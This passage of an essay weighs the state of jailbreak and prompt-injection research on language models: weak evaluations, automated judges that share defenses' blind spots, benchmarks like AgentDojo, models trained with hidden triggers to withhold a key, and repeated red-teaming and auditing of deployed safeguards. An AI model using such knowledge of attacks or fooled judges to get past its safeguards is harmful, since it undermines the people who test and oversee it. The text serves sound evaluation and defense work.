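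Rando and colleagues also argue that the problems are harder to solve. Programs reliably found the strongest attacks on images, whereas the best attacks on language models often came from people. Defenders can prove few theorems without a bounded set of inputs. Evaluation is harder too, partly because of the automated judges. If a defense screens answers with a filter that resembles the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defense can score almost perfectly without stopping them.

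One proposal is that researchers decide whether a paper attacking a system is meant to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A loose definition of harm is acceptable in the first case if the danger is clear, but the second calls for a narrow problem with exact rules, like the old limit on how much an attack could change an image's pixels. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* criticizes work that does neither, and compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams raced for the best image-recognition score. FAR.AI's testers could already draw on 67 known techniques in 2026, so one more is unlikely to teach anyone much unless it reveals a new kind of flaw.

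Schwinn and colleagues suggest a narrow problem in which a developer trains a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and attackers try to extract the key. Everyone knows that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails, it was too weak. When an attack fails against an ordinary defense, it is harder to tell whether the attack was weak or the defense was strong. Checking whether an attack extracted the key also requires no judge.

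### Replies to that argument

One reply is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real ones. The limit on pixel changes was always a simplification, and research on narrow problems can miss serious weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues concede that this counts against their own proposal. They note that people discovered by hand that simple rewordings of harmful requests could jailbreak most leading models, after automated attacks had missed this.

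Language may also give defenders an advantage they lacked with images. A filter can check whether an answer's meaning is dangerous, whatever trick produced it, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such filters have done well in practice. A language model also never needs to give out certain information, while an image classifier must still label real cats correctly. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, so even a rule against ever explaining something is difficult to define and test.

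The most direct reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement in the worst case. UK AISI's comparison of two models complicates that answer, because an expert needed more time to jailbreak the later one, even though its safeguard also failed. Automated attacks have also improved, and the search by Nasr and colleagues did almost as well as their best individual contestant.

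The paper's 2026 version has a new title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The title is too strong and goes further than the abstract, which warns only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. There is good support for the narrower complaint that researchers still lack a reliable way to measure progress against the best possible attack, and that many academic papers on jailbreaks do not help them find one.

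### Other academic contributions

A fair comparison asks the same things of each contribution: what other people gained from it, and how it fared when outsiders tested it.

| Contribution | What others gained | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A method that later image defenses build on | Kept its claimed robustness in 2018 |
| Certified guarantees | Proofs that no attack within the stated limits can overturn | Sound, but mostly for small models and narrow kinds of change |
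| AgentDojo | A shared place to test agents against prompt injection | Its fixed attacks proved too weak, but the environment remains useful |
| CaMeL | An agent design that stops planted text from adding steps to a plan | Untested by attack in the 2025 study |

AgentDojo, released in 2024 by a group that included Jie Zhang and Tramèr of ETH Zurich, may be the best recent example of an academic contribution that others rely on. Nasr and colleagues used it as a common setting for eight of the twelve defenses they tested, and could run much stronger attacks in it than the fixed ones it came with. Rando and colleagues, who include Zhang and Tramèr, count it among the more rigorous tests, but note that it is a simulation and that adding new tasks takes a lot of work.

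Universities don't work alone on defenses either. CaMeL's designers included Google DeepMind staff as well as Tramèr. Certified guarantees fit the traditional academic role better, but Schwinn and colleagues expect the size of language models and the complexity of language to widen the already large gap between what researchers can prove and what attacks show.

A rough calculation suggests that the labor a university team needs to build one sound defense could instead re-evaluate about 107 published ones. Tramèr's group of four spent two months testing thirteen defenses, or about 0.6 months of one person's labor per defense if they worked full time. Carlini gives the example of someone who spends six months building one. In the hand-built tests of 2018 and 2020, two of 22 image defenses held up, or one in eleven. At that rate, producing one sound defense would take 66 months of labor.

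The two defenses that held up were adversarial training and a variant of it, and that one idea has probably done more for robustness than breaking a hundred obscure defenses could. Outside testing is most valuable when people are about to rely on a defense, or when many researchers are about to build on it. In those cases, it is probably the best use of an academic's time. Otherwise, developing a better benchmark or a sound training method would do more good.

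The contributions also depend on one another, since adversarial training stood out from other defenses in 2018 only after Athalye and colleagues had attacked them all.

### Whether breaks lead to better defenses

The history of image defenses is discouraging about how much builders learn when earlier defenses are broken. Carlini noticed in 2020 that some builders argued at length that their defenses did more than obstruct the attacker's search, and that every one of those defenses only obstructed it. These builders had read about the earlier failures and learned to deny the flaw, but not to avoid it. Adversarially trained networks did score better on RobustBench after 2020. Breaks may have helped by steering researchers toward adversarial training, which worked, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

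Repeated testing of deployed products has a better record. During UK AISI's work with OpenAI, the testers found a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. OpenAI used the testers' universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring system. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, also points to concrete improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. All these organizations have reason to present the work as a success, but the method is sensible because people who already knew the system attacked it again after each repair.

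Academic re-evaluations seldom go beyond one round. The attackers publish, the builders may propose a repair, and often nobody tests the repair. A university group could follow a defense through several versions, but reviewers who want novelty would care little about the third attack on the same system.

### Formal auditors

Formal auditors could have access that academics lack, and could do the repeated testing that conferences don't reward. An outside evaluator embedded in an AI company could examine safeguards before release and switch them off one at a time. A law requiring audits could also prevent companies from opting out of testing. OpenAI's agreements with the British and American institutes are voluntary, so they don't prevent this.

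Neither arrangement would ensure that the auditor's attacks were any good. If an auditor reports that 200 hours of attacks all failed, a regulator needs to know whether the same team could have beaten a weak defense. Academics could help answer that by giving auditors open models with planted weaknesses, such as the hidden trigger that Schwinn and colleagues propose. If an auditor can't find the planted trigger, its failure to break a commercial product shouldn't convince anyone that the product is safe.

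Auditors would also use academic work in other ways. FAR.AI took many of its attack techniques from published papers, and any tester who relies on automated judges needs independent measurements of the judges' errors. Auditors could replace academics in the routine testing of closed products, because a customer account is a poor substitute for inside access.

Embedded evaluators and auditors would be poor replacements for academics where publication matters most. A company may require an embedded evaluator to keep findings confidential, and an auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods. Academics could then repeat some of an auditor's tests and publish the results, including any weaknesses the auditor missed.
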